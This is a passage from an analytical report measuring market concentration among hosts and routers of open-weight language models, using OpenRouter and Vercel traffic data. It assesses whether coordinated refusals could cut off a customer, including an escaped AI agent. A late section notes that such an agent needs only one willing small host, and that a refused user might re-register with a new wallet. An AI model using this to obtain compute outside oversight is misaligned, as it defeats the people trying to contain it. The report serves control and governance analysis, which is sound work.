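| Host | Tokens (billions) | Share (percent) | Share squared | Mainly serves |
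|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 1,610 | 15.4 | 238.6 | its own models |
| Tencent | 1,030 | 9.9 | 97.6 | its own models |
| Nvidia | 978 | 9.4 | 88.0 | its own models, free |
| DeepSeek | 876 | 8.4 | 70.6 | its own models |
| Z.AI | 575 | 5.5 | 30.5 | its own models |
| Novita | 571 | 5.5 | 30.0 | other makers' models |
| GMICloud | 538 | 5.2 | 26.7 | other makers' models |
| DeepInfra | 528 | 5.1 | 25.6 | other makers' models |
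| SiliconFlow | 397 | 3.8 | 14.5 | other makers' models |
| Relace | 368 | 3.5 | 12.4 | other makers' models |
| 63 others | 2,952 | 28.3 | 42.9 | mixed |
| Total | 10,423 | 100 | 677 | |

The four largest hosts served 4,494 billion of the 10,423 billion tokens, so CR4 is 43 percent. The ten largest served 7,471 billion, so CR10 is 72 percent. The squared shares add up to an HHI of 677, which gives an effective number of 10,000 / 677 ≈ 15 companies. This HHI is well below the level that the 2023 merger guidelines treat as concentrated. Xiaomi accounts for more than a third of the HHI, and the 63 smallest hosts together account for 6 percent.

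Interrupting more than half of this traffic would require six companies to refuse service together, and interrupting 90 percent would require twenty. The other 53 hosts handled the remaining 10 percent.

Orders to shut down the largest hosts would have to come from more than one country, because three of the top four are Chinese and one is American. Eleven Chinese hosts (Xiaomi, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.AI, SiliconFlow, StreamLake, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) together carried 54 percent of the estimated open-weight traffic. A US order that bound only American hosts would leave at least that much running, unless OpenRouter, an American company, stopped passing requests to the Chinese hosts.

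### Makers and independent hosts

The four largest hosts are all makers that mainly serve their own models. Together, all the makers in the estimate, including smaller ones such as Mistral and Poolside, carried about 6.3 trillion tokens, or 61 percent. Independent hosts carried the other 4.1 trillion. The division is rough because a few makers, including Alibaba and Baidu, also serve other companies' models.

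If a maker refuses service, the effect depends on who else serves its model. DeepSeek's customers could move to a dozen or more other hosts without changing models. Xiaomi's large share is harder to interpret because the table does not show how many other companies had its models ready to serve. If none did, its customers would have to switch to a different model or wait for another host to set up Xiaomi's. Most could probably switch models quickly, since on OpenRouter that means changing the model's name in the request, but the new model may do the job less well.

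If Nvidia stopped hosting models, its customers might not find another host that offers them for free. Vantage puts Nvidia's billings at zero, and a free version of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra was still among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December. Other companies could serve the same weights, but they would have to cover the cost or charge for it.

Among independent hosts the largest shares are closer together:

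| Independent host | Tokens (billions) | Share of independent traffic (percent) | Share of all open-weight traffic (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novita | 571 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| GMICloud | 538 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| DeepInfra | 528 | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| SiliconFlow | 397 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Relace | 368 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| StreamLake | 334 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| CoreWeave | 227 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Together AI | 164 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
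| AtlasCloud | 145 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| DigitalOcean | 131 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The four largest hosts have 49 percent of independent traffic, and the HHI is about 855, equivalent to about 12 hosts of equal size. If all four refused service, about a fifth of the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter would stop until customers or the router found substitutes. The four largest model makers could interrupt more than twice as much.

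Some of the best-known hosts rank near the bottom. Fireworks carried 50 billion tokens, or 0.5 percent of the open-weight estimate, and Groq carried 31 billion. Such hosts may serve most of their traffic directly, so their rank here is a poor measure of their overall size.

The ranking of the independent hosts is also unstable. Vantage observed no traffic for Inference.net in August, but by 1 December it carried about a tenth of the tokens for the September version of V4.1 Flash, or roughly 200 billion a day. Either Inference.net grew from almost nothing within three months, or Vantage had missed its traffic. If the growth was real, a host with no visible customers can become substantial within months, which would make a coordinated refusal harder to sustain. The shares of the largest hosts had also changed a good deal by late November.

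### Stealth models and free use

The estimate depends most on whether the models under the Stealth entry, which had more than a fifth of all tokens that day, count as open-weight. If they do, perhaps because their makers published them soon afterwards, the total rises to 14.42 trillion tokens. Stealth then holds 27.7 percent, which contributes 769 points to the HHI. Every other share is multiplied by 10.42 / 14.42, so the other hosts' contribution is multiplied by the square of that, falling from 677 to 354. The HHI therefore rises from 677 to 1,123, and the effective number of hosts falls from 15 to 9.

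This calculation treats Stealth as one company, which it may not be. If many small makers shared the label, the index would be barely above 354. If one maker already in the table were behind all of it, the index would be higher than 1,123. The increase would be largest if that maker were Xiaomi, the largest host. Xiaomi has 11.2 percent of the larger total, so combining it with Stealth would add 2 × 27.7 × 11.2, or about 620 points, and bring the index to about 1,740, just below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Nothing in the table suggests that Xiaomi is behind Stealth.

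Removing free use has a smaller effect. In the open-weight estimate, Vantage lists zero billings for Nvidia, Poolside, Thinking Machines and a few tiny hosts, which together handled 1.23 trillion tokens. Excluding them raises the index to 752, because the large hosts then have bigger shares of the remaining total.

| Version of the estimate | Tokens (trillions) | CR4 (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
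|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.42 | 43 | 677 | 15 |
| With Stealth as one separate host | 14.42 | 53 | 1,123 | 9 |
| With Stealth as part of Xiaomi | 14.42 | 59 | 1,742 | 6 |
| Without hosts that billed nothing | 9.19 | 45 | 752 | 13 |
| Independent hosts only | 4.11 | 49 | 855 | 12 |

The fourth row still includes some free use. A host with mostly paid traffic can offer one model at no charge, and another company can pay for a giveaway. Dataconomy reports that promotions by makers of coding tools such as Cline raised the token count of the MiniMax M2.5 model. Xiaomi's traffic looks mostly paid, because its estimated billings come to 18 cents per million tokens, slightly more than DeepInfra's 16 cents.

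Free users matter for a study of refusals because they may behave differently from paying ones. If a model disappeared, a developer trying it for free might not look for a replacement, while a company with a paid product built on it would quickly look for another host.

### What the token counts leave out

The estimate treats each host as entirely open or entirely closed, which creates errors in both directions. It counts some closed traffic because some of the model makers it includes, such as Alibaba and Mistral, also sell closed models. It also misses traffic to the open-weight models that Google, Amazon and Microsoft serve. Google, for example, was one of the 29 hosts of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in November.

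Even the largest possible errors of this kind would change the results little. If all 1.62 trillion tokens in the unnamed row were open-weight, its owner would be the largest host, but CR4 would still be about 43 percent and the HHI would be 688. If all of Xiaomi's tokens came from closed models, CR4 would fall to 39 percent and the HHI to 614. The second case is unlikely because Tunguz lists Xiaomi's MiMo and Tencent's Hy3 among the open models that gained share in the first half of 2026.

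Token counts also may not be comparable across hosts, because different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can produce different counts for the same text. OpenRouter warns that each count comes from the host's or maker's own tokenizer. If Xiaomi's tokenizer produced 20 percent more tokens than the others for the same text, Xiaomi's corrected share would be 13.2 percent and the HHI would fall from 677 to about 637.

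Cached text distorts the comparison more. Nearly all tokens in DeepSeek's November mix were cached input, so a host serving a trillion tokens with that mix would have to do fresh work on only about 28 billion. A host serving 100 billion tokens of ordinary chat, half of them new, would do fresh work on 50 billion. The second host would do more computing but look ten times smaller in Vantage's table. Hosts still have to store cached tokens and read them back, but the table's shares are a poor measure of how much hardware each host has.

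Measuring shares by spending could correct for some of this, because cached tokens have low prices. Vantage estimates that the 73 hosts billed $5.48 million that day. DeepSeek had the largest share at 11 percent, followed by SiliconFlow with 10, Z.AI with 9 and Together AI with 7. The CR4 is 37 percent and the HHI is about 606, so spending is a little less concentrated than token volume. Xiaomi falls from first place by tokens to seventh by spending, and Nvidia drops out of the ranking.

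But the dollar figures are too unreliable to replace the token counts. Vantage's total for all hosts is $17 million a day. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's annualized revenue was $140 million in July. If that came mainly from its 5.5 percent fee, customers were spending about $7 million a day, or $9 million after one more month of growth at the rate Asplund reports. Vantage's total is nearly twice that. An error of the same proportion for every host would leave their shares unchanged, but some estimates look further off than others. The one for Fireworks comes to $4.22 per million tokens, more than three times what Fireworks charged for output from V4.1 Flash in October. Fireworks may have been serving much more expensive models, or the estimate may be wrong.

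Even Vantage's total of 18.4 trillion tokens a day might be too high. OpenRouter reported "10+ trillion" a day one week before that count, and in September its home page still listed more than 300 trillion a month, or about 10 trillion a day. But companies often leave such round numbers unchanged while traffic grows, and 18.4 trillion falls between 10 trillion and the 30 trillion a day of late November. The Stealth entry may also have been a short burst.

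A single day is a small sample. In the 24 hours ending on Monday, 7 December, eight of the ten largest models on OpenRouter processed between 18 and 78 percent more tokens than in the previous 24 hours. The other two, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and the free Nemotron 3 Ultra, processed fewer. A table for a Sunday would probably give more weight to free models and less to models people use at work.

The most serious limit is who uses OpenRouter. Aubakirova and Midha acknowledge that its data exclude large companies' internal systems and models that people run on their own machines, though they call the data a representative view of how people use language models. Yicai Global says the data also miss model makers' own services, the big clouds and consumer apps. Tunguz describes OpenRouter as close to the frontier, a place where developers can compare prices daily and switch models quickly, and thinks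 open models are still only a fraction of all inference.

OpenRouter's mix of tasks is also distinctive. More than half of open-weight use in the 2025 study was roleplay and storytelling. Programming grew from 11 percent to more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter during 2025, according to Dataconomy. The owners of coding agents can change hosts by editing a setting.

These habits probably make OpenRouter's traffic look less concentrated among hosts than traffic elsewhere. Its customers chose a service built to spread requests over many hosts. A bank with a yearly contract with one cloud sends all its open-weight traffic to that host, and would need weeks of legal and security checks to replace it.

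## How OpenRouter's traffic moved between hosts in one week of November 2026

Vantage's table for Friday, 27 November 2026, also shows how much each host's share and token count had changed in seven days. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, changed most. Its share fell by 34.1 points to 12.5 percent, so it had apparently carried about 47 percent of OpenRouter's tokens a week earlier. Dividing each host's tokens by its growth factor gives the last column below. Unlike the August estimate for open-weight models, these shares include hosts of closed models.

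| Host | Tokens, 27 November (trillions) | Share (percent) | Change in share (points) | Growth in tokens | Implied tokens a week earlier (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.16 | 16.7 | +13.4 | +261% | 1.7 |
| Tencent | 4.59 | 12.5 | −34.1 | −81% | 24.2 |
| DeepInfra | 2.70 | 7.8 | +4.0 | +58% | 1.7 |
| Wafer | 1.88 | 5.3 | +2.5 | +37% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | 1.67 | 4.9 | +1.4 | +9% | 1.5 |
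| Unnamed, probably Google | 1.07 | 3.8 | +1.1 | +23% | 0.9 |
| All hosts (calculated) | about 36.8 | 100 | | −29% | about 51.8 |

A week before the 27th, Tencent's 46.6 percent share alone would have contributed about 2,170 points to the HHI. The other hosts add between 50 and 160, which puts the index between about 2,220 and 2,330, equivalent to fewer than five hosts of equal size. On the 27th, the squared shares of the fifteen largest hosts added up to 596. The remaining hosts held 31.9 percent, with none above 1.7 percent, so they add at most 54. The index was therefore between 596 and 650, equivalent to 15 to 17 hosts of equal size. The August estimate of 677 left out closed-model hosts, and leaving them out on the 27th would raise the index to between 690 and 940.

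OpenRouter's apparent shift from highly concentrated to unconcentrated in seven days depends almost entirely on one figure, Tencent's 24.2 trillion tokens.

### Traffic that moved and traffic that stopped

A host's share can change even if no customer switches hosts, because it also depends on total traffic. Dividing Tencent's tokens by its share gives a total of about 37 trillion tokens on the 27th (4.59 / 0.125) and 52 trillion a week earlier (24.2 / 0.466). DeepSeek's figures give nearly the same totals. OpenRouter's total daily traffic therefore appears to have fallen by about 15 trillion tokens.

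Tencent lost 19.6 trillion tokens. The other hosts together gained 4.6 trillion, rising from 27.6 to 32.2 trillion, so less than a quarter of Tencent's lost traffic could have moved to them. On these figures, most of the lost traffic either stopped or left OpenRouter. Thanksgiving, the day before the 27th, is a poor explanation for the drop because OpenAI's traffic grew.

The drop in total traffic also inflated the other hosts' gains, because a host's share would have risen by about 40 percent even if its traffic had not changed. This effect accounts for all of OpenAI's 1.4-percentage-point gain and nearly half of Wafer's 2.5-point gain, but only about a tenth of DeepSeek's 13.4-point gain. DeepSeek's daily traffic grew by about 4.5 trillion tokens.

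The displayed token counts and shares are not fully consistent. Dividing a host's tokens by its share should give the same total for every host, but the result is 34.6 trillion for DeepInfra, 34.1 trillion for OpenAI and 28 trillion for the unnamed host. Vantage uses stored snapshots, and the shares and token counts may come from different ones. These gaps have little effect on the index and are far too small to account for Tencent's fall.

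Vantage does not say whether the changes compare single days or whole weeks. Single days fit better with the 210 trillion tokens that Yicai Global reported for the week to 22 November, because an average of 52 trillion a day would come to more than 360 trillion a week.

### What Tencent had been serving

In October, OpenRouter's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) listed six models from this host, all made by Tencent. The company then released two models with more appeal. It announced Hy4 on 4 November (Tencent, 2026) and released the weights on 20 November (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*, 2026). The cheaper Hy4 flash came out on 16 November (TechNode, *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%*, 2026).

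Hy4 flash alone could not have accounted for 24.2 trillion tokens on 20 November. OpenRouter counted 56.6 trillion tokens for the model in the thirty days to 7 December, including 8.6 trillion in the last week and about 24.4 trillion in the week before. That leaves about 23.6 trillion for its first eight days, which would fall short even if customers had used them all on 20 November. No other Tencent model reached the month's top ten, where the tenth-placed model had 16.3 trillion.

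The most plausible other candidate is the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which had 65 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. TMTPOST's *Tencent Cloud's TokenHub Crosses 5 Trillion Daily Token Milestone* reported in June that Tencent's cloud platform sold DeepSeek models alongside its own, so Tencent could have served this one. But the platform's entire volume in June was about a fifth of what Tencent would have had to serve through OpenRouter alone in November, and Tencent was not among the 29 hosts that OpenRouter listed for the September version.

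A very low price might have drawn the traffic. Two notes from a price-tracking site, overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts output prices for V4 Flash models* (2026) and *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026), give OpenRouter's headline price for the October version, in dollars per million tokens:

| Date of change | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| 13 November | 0.150 | 0.60 |
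| 14 November | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 16 November | 0.020 | 0.108 |
| 17 November | 0.036 | 0.50 |
| 19 November | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 20 November | 0.036 | 0.50 |

A headline price can belong to any host, though the site attributes these changes to DeepSeek. The 9 November price matches what Relace charged for the September version, and the 13 November price matches DeepSeek's own. Some host sold output unusually cheaply on the 16th and again on the 19th, each time for about a day. The second offer had ended by the 20th, when Tencent's traffic supposedly peaked, and nothing links either offer to Tencent.

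A free offer is even less likely. The headline price never reached zero, and OpenRouter ranks free versions separately, as it does with Nemotron 3 Ultra. A free DeepSeek listing that served most of the tokens on a 24-trillion-token day would have made the monthly top ten, but no such listing appeared there.

The remaining possibility is a counting error. If 24.2 trillion was Tencent's traffic for a week rather than a day, its daily figure was about 3.5 trillion, close to what Hy4 flash alone averaged in late November. The total for all hosts that Friday would then be about 31 trillion, close to the daily average of 30 trillion implied by Yicai Global's weekly figure. A real spike would have made that Friday about twice as busy as the average of the other six days.

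The cause can't be determined from the public figures, but an error explains them better than a one-day rush to Tencent. If there was an error, total traffic would have grown during the week instead of shrinking, Tencent would have gained tokens, and the HHI would have risen from below about 560 to roughly 600 to 650. The apparent collapse is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a large host leaves.

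### How price moves traffic

Price can move a great deal of traffic through a router without customers doing anything. Because OpenRouter's default draw uses the inverse square of the price, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent raises its weight by 1 / 0.9² − 1, or 23 percent. Economists measure such responses as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one percent change in price. For a host with share s, the draw alone gives

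elasticity = −2 × (1 − s),

which is close to −2 for a small host. The draw does not govern all traffic, however, because customers can override it.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how usage responds to price from 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models at particular hosts. High-quality models tend to be both expensive and popular, which can hide the effect of price. To address this, they compared hosts of the same model on the same day, adjusting for each host's usual popularity with that model, its speed, its response time and the length of text it accepted. The estimated elasticity was −1.11 (standard error 0.22). A simpler version that adjusted for differences between models, but not between hosts, gave −1.08.

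At an elasticity of −1.11, a 10 percent price cut brings a host about 12 percent more tokens, roughly half of what the draw alone would bring. The response is probably smaller because many customers fix their host or care more about speed than price. The estimate may also be too low because it uses the list price of input tokens, which few agent programs pay on most of their input. Demirer and colleagues caution that some of the response may come from OpenRouter's algorithm rather than from customers. Direct customers may respond less to price because they have no router to switch them between hosts.

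Ordinary price changes probably do not explain the movements in Vantage's table. At this elasticity, Tencent would have had to raise its prices about 4.5-fold to lose 81 percent of its tokens, and DeepSeek would have had to cut its prices by more than two-thirds to grow as it did. But the estimate reflects ordinary daily variation, so it may not hold for changes this large. It also cannot predict the effect of ending a free offer, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

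The prices customers pay also show that they respond to price but have other preferences too. OpenRouter publishes each endpoint's average input price after cache discounts for the September version of V4.1 Flash. On 1 December, eight endpoints averaged less than 2 cents per million input tokens and together had 52 percent of the traffic. Twelve averaged more than 4 cents and together had 7 percent. Yet the third-largest endpoint, with 9.4 percent, cost almost five times as much as the cheapest. High traffic may also be partly responsible for low prices, since a busy host can find more of its input already in its cache and charge less for it.

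Tencent's earlier Hy3 preview is the best example of a free offer. OpenRouter offered it for free in early May, according to *The mysterious Hy3 LLM is topping OpenRouter Model Rankings* (2026). By 25 May the free endpoint was gone, but the model led the weekly rankings on paid use alone, at 6.6 cents per million input tokens. The free period may have introduced customers who then stayed, although the low price could have attracted them anyway.

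Hy4 flash was cheap from the start. Telecompaper's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash AI model with lower inference costs* lists its prices per million tokens as 7 cents for new input, 0.3 cents for cached input and 28.1 cents for output. In the agent mix used earlier for DeepSeek's prices, that averages 0.8 cents per million tokens, compared with 1.3 cents at DeepSeek. Even so, Hy4 flash lost 65 percent of its weekly traffic by 7 December. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 28 percent in the same week, so the customers did not simply return to it. OpenRouter's rankings don't show why Hy4 flash's traffic fell.

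### Withdrawals and failures

If a host with a share s of a model's traffic fails and all its requests move to the remaining hosts, each remaining host's load is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s) under the default draw. In the earlier example, host A receives 73 percent of first attempts, so if it fails, hosts B and C must each take almost four times as many requests as before. They can do this only if they have enough machines and accept the customers.

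One documented withdrawal is DeepSeek's move from the September version of V4.1 Flash to its October update. The September version processed about 98 trillion tokens in the thirty days to 7 November, which began shortly before the change, and 61.7 trillion in the next thirty. It still ranked second on OpenRouter in early December. Usage probably fell more because customers chose the newer version than because they had trouble finding the old one.

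A smaller host, Doubleword, stopped accepting requests for the original April version of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 30 October. Doubleword recommends the July version as a replacement in *DeepSeek V4-Flash*. No public figures show where its customers went, but OpenRouter still had 13 hosts for the April version in mid-November, so they did not need to change models.

Vantage's November table also shows two possible unannounced exits. AtlasCloud's traffic fell by 100 percent in seven days, and that of StepFun, a Chinese model maker, fell by 99.4 percent. Together they had handled about 1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. The table can't distinguish a deliberate withdrawal from an outage or a gap in Vantage's data. AtlasCloud may really have withdrawn from at least one model, the September version of V4.1 Flash. OpenRouter listed it as a host for that model in November, but no endpoint on the 1 December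 list charged its old price. The table can't show which hosts picked up the lost traffic, because the amounts are too small to pick out from the larger hosts' daily swings.

### What this implies for an access cut

Other hosts were still accepting requests during all these withdrawals, so the router could send the traffic to them. If many hosts refused the same customer at once, the router would try them one after another and be refused each time. The price elasticity wouldn't help predict the outcome either, because it measures how customers choose among companies that are willing to sell.

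The figures are more informative about hosts that stay outside an agreement to refuse. Wafer handled 29 billion tokens on Vantage's August day and 1.88 trillion on 27 November, 65 times as many. Cohere's traffic grew 42-fold and Nebius's 47-fold. TypeSafe, the eighth-largest host in November with 794 billion tokens, was not in the August table. Neither was Pareto Inference, which gained 1.5 points of share in the November week. Organisers who had asked every host in that table to refuse would have missed both.

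Much of this growth may be cached text, so it does not prove that small hosts could quickly replace the large ones for everybody. But one refused customer, such as an escaped AI agent, needs only a tiny part of the small hosts' capacity, so a single willing host with the right model is enough.

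## Hugging Face, Vercel and OpenRouter as routers

Hugging Face used to run its own router through its Inference Providers service, which let people call open-weight models from the Hugging Face site and sent each request to one of several hosts. On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face replaced this router with OpenRouter's for language models. Hanouti and colleagues describe OpenRouter's router as choosing among more than 80 hosts.

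Users keep the same access token and request format, but OpenRouter now picks the host and any fallback. Users can still choose a host by adding the host's name to the model name, or turn hosts off in their settings, according to passages from the announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), a Japanese news page. The switch applies only to language models, not to image, video or speech models.

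According to OpenRouter's own measurements in the same passages, the new routing cut capacity errors by 46 percent, shortened the wait for the first token by 16.9 percent and raised throughput by 16.3 percent. The passages don't give the starting error rate, but if two requests in a hundred had failed because the host was full, about one in a hundred would fail now. Fireworks AI, a host that competes with routers for customers, argues that a router can protect requests from outages and unusually slow responses but cannot speed up the typical response, because the host decides how its machines run. OpenRouter's figures could still be right, since sending more requests to faster hosts improves the average even if no host gets faster.

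The order in which requests pass through the companies affects refusals more than the speed does. Before the switch, a customer whom OpenRouter turned away could go to Hugging Face, so both companies had to refuse a customer to block them from both routers. Now either company can block a language-model request that starts at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether OpenRouter can tell one Hugging Face user from another. If it sees only one large account, it would have to ask Hugging Face to act against an individual.

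When Hugging Face launched its third-party inference service, users could enter a key from their own account with a host, and the host billed them directly, according to heise online's *Hugging Face offers serverless inferences by third parties, at no extra cost*. Anyone with such an account can also send requests straight to the host without using a router.

The switch left concentration among hosts roughly unchanged, because the hosts and their machines stayed the same. Among routers, it raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 2ab, as a merger would, where a and b are the two routers' percentage shares of routed traffic. For example, if OpenRouter had 85 percent of all routed traffic and Hugging Face 2 percent, the index would have risen by 2 × 85 × 2 = 340 points. Hugging Face's real share is not public.

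### Vercel's index

Vercel, a company that runs websites and applications for developers, has a router called AI Gateway and publishes a monthly index of the router's traffic. The first index drew on seven months of use by more than 200,000 teams. The July edition, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), puts the gateway's volume at tens of trillions of tokens a month.

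Open-weight models grew from a small part of that volume to most of it within a few months. The table's last column gives the average price of an open-weight token divided by that of a closed one, calculated using the shares in the same row.

| Month (2026) | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Open price as a share of closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11–13% | under 4% | under 0.35 |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | 0.10 |
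| July | 36% | nearly 9% | 0.18 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |

The August figures come from Kitson (2026), *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the July figures come from Vercel. April has two values, 11 percent from the July edition and 13 percent from the September edition. Vercel warns that it may revise figures for earlier months.

For August, the price calculation is

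(14 / 56) / (86 / 44) ≈ 0.13,

so an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one. If every open-weight model disappeared from the gateway, more than half of the tokens would stop but only a seventh of the spending. Vercel values all tokens at list price, even when customers use their own keys and may have negotiated discounts.

The daily share kept rising into the autumn. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) put it at 28.4 percent on 24 June and 62 percent on 22 August. In October heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70 percent for the first time, close to the 71.7 percent that Hanouti and colleagues gave for OpenRouter in November.

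That agreement is useful because the two routers have different customers. Vercel's traffic comes from applications that businesses and consumers already use, so experiments and free trials on OpenRouter cannot fully explain the shift to open-weight models. But only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, so the volume may depend on a few heavy users.

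### What Vercel's figures say about hosts

Vercel does not publish a table of hosts, but its method notes give some indication of who serves open-weight models. For token and spending shares, the July edition counts as open-weight only the traffic of four makers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Vercel calls this method conservative. The separate customer adoption figure counts open-weight models regardless of who served them.

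Read literally, this means that 29 percent of June's tokens went to four first-party hosts, with DeepSeek alone handling 22.6 percent. Anthropic had 32 percent of the tokens, Google 24 and OpenAI 10.3. The unclaimed remainder is

100 − 29 − 32 − 24 − 10.3 = 4.7 percent.

DeepSeek would have carried 67 percent (22.6 / 33.7) of the open-weight traffic if independent hosts of open-weight models had all of that remainder, and 78 percent if they had none of it. Either way, the HHI among hosts would be at least 4,500, equivalent to little more than two equal companies. On OpenRouter, by contrast, DeepSeek's own service had 8.4 percent of the estimated open-weight traffic on the August day.

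The estimate is invalid if Vercel's charts credit DeepSeek with every token its models produced, including those from other hosts. Vercel's name for them, "lab-share charts", suggests that they do, but the explanation of the method suggests otherwise. Google's share might also include open-weight models that Google hosts. The figures therefore give reason to suspect, but do not prove, that some routers send a far larger share of traffic to the models' makers than OpenRouter does.

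DeepSeek's high ranking on the gateway was also new. It had less than 1 percent of the tokens in April but ranked second, behind Anthropic, in July. DeepSeek's V4 Flash alone produced nearly a fifth of July's tokens, 70 percent more than the next model.

### The public routers by volume

OpenRouter is much the largest router with a published total.

| Router | Published volume | Tokens per day | Period |
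|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 210 trillion a week | 30 trillion | November 2026 |
| OpenRouter | over 300 trillion a month | over 10 trillion | September 2026 |
| Vercel AI Gateway | tens of trillions a month | about 0.7 to 3.3 trillion | June 2026 |
| Databricks Unity Gateway | shares only | unknown | November 2026 |
| Hugging Face, Cloudflare, Portkey, Helicone | no comparable figure | unknown | |

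If "tens of trillions" means 20 to 99 trillion, and Vercel's volume was still in that range when OpenRouter reported 10 trillion a day, OpenRouter had between 75 and 94 percent of the two routers' combined traffic. The HHI for a market of just these two would be between 6,300 and 8,800. Vercel handled 29 percent more tokens in June than in May, so its share in September may have been higher than this estimate. OpenRouter roughly tripled its volume by late November.

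Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, publishes usage shares by provider, drawn from thousands of enterprises that use its Unity Gateway. It charts open-weight and closed models separately, each by tokens and by spending. The closed-model chart lists Anthropic and OpenAI, so "provider" seems to mean the company that made the model. If so, Databricks' index, like Vercel's, doesn't show which hosts run the models.

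Smaller routers can also have very large customers. Inworld, which offers both routing and hosting, says a customised version of Google's Gemma handles about 600 billion tokens a day for one company, Janitor. The largest independent host on OpenRouter on the August day, Novita, handled 571 billion there. Inworld says such a workload does badly on a router that relies on other companies' machines, because the customer cannot control how long a host keeps its cached text. Inworld sells the alternative, but its argument is plausible for agents and long conversations, which rely heavily on cached text.

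OpenRouter leads, but its lead is hard to express as a share of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every existing measurement of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and relies on OpenRouter's open-weight share partly because OpenRouter is willing to publish it.

### Gateways that companies run themselves

A company can run its own router instead of using a public one. The best-known program for this is LiteLLM, which is open source and connects to more than 100 services through one interface, according to Vercel's comparison of OpenRouter's rivals. The company installs LiteLLM on its own servers and adds a key for each of its host accounts. Its applications send all their requests to LiteLLM, which picks a host, forwards the request, records the cost and tries another host if the first one fails.

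When a company uses LiteLLM to send requests to a host, the host receives them as direct traffic. The requests don't pass through OpenRouter or Vercel, so neither company's statistics include them. If a company used LiteLLM to divide a trillion tokens a day among four hosts, the table above would not count any of those tokens.

Privacy is one reason to do this. Sacra's *Split LLM Gateway Control Planes*, a note from a firm that researches private companies, says teams that run LiteLLM or Helicone often want to keep keys, logs and prompts away from third parties. Large companies also want to control how their staff use models. Kong, another gateway, lets a company decide which employees or systems may call which models and at what cost, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*.

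Cost is another reason to connect directly, though mainly for large customers. At OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee, a firm that buys $100,000 of inference a year pays an extra $5,500, far less than an engineer's time would cost. A firm that buys $10 million pays $550,000 unless it has negotiated a discount, which is enough to hire people to run its own gateway. The host GMI Cloud recommends connecting directly when an application uses only one or two models, needs very fast responses, or has engineers who can maintain the switching between hosts. It adds that this maintenance is ongoing because hosts keep changing their interfaces.

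Public routers therefore probably lose some of their biggest customers as those customers grow, which would make the published statistics a poor guide to big companies' choice of hosts.

If a company runs its own gateway, such as LiteLLM, no outsider can refuse it service there. LiteLLM has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the program, and an installed copy would keep working if its makers withdrew it. But each host behind the gateway can still refuse service by closing the company's account.

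### What a router can refuse

OpenRouter showed in November how quickly a router can cut off a host. Over several months, the security company Dragos had sent about two million test prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any attempt to use the key showed which prompt had leaked. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that at least three hosts showed signs of a breach.

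On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of endpoints with zero data retention, which do not store prompts and answers after a request. Some of these were taken off as a precaution, with no finding against them. Their hosts can still serve other OpenRouter customers, but customers who require zero data retention can no longer reach these endpoints. OpenRouter wants proof from the hosts before it restores the status. It has also begun checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties, which could expose some of the resellers that make the number of hosts look larger than it is.

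A router can also act against customers by closing an account, withdrawing a model or filtering individual requests. According to Vercel's comparison, Cloudflare, Portkey, Helicone and LiteLLM offered content filters, while Vercel's own gateway did not yet filter model output.

These measures apply only to the router's own service. The three hosts OpenRouter dropped can still sell directly to customers and receive requests from other routers. OpenRouter had not named the three by 1 December, so another router could not simply copy its decision. Hugging Face's language-model requests, however, now depend on OpenRouter's routing, so a host that OpenRouter removes presumably becomes unavailable for those requests too. Hugging Face's old router could have kept it.

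A person whose account is closed may also be able to open another. In September OpenRouter's home page let people sign up with Google, GitHub or MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Someone with a new wallet can look like a new customer unless their payment or pattern of use identifies them. When OpenRouter announced its sale to Stripe, it praised Stripe's handling of fraud and abuse and said it expected the problem to get harder for AI companies. The sale could therefore help OpenRouter keep out customers it has refused, especially if Stripe can link an account to payments elsewhere.

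In the same announcement, OpenRouter promised to keep every model "on equal footing" and not to let any parent company change that. Under this promise of neutrality between models, it can still exclude a host for breaking its rules, as the November removals show, or comply with government demands.

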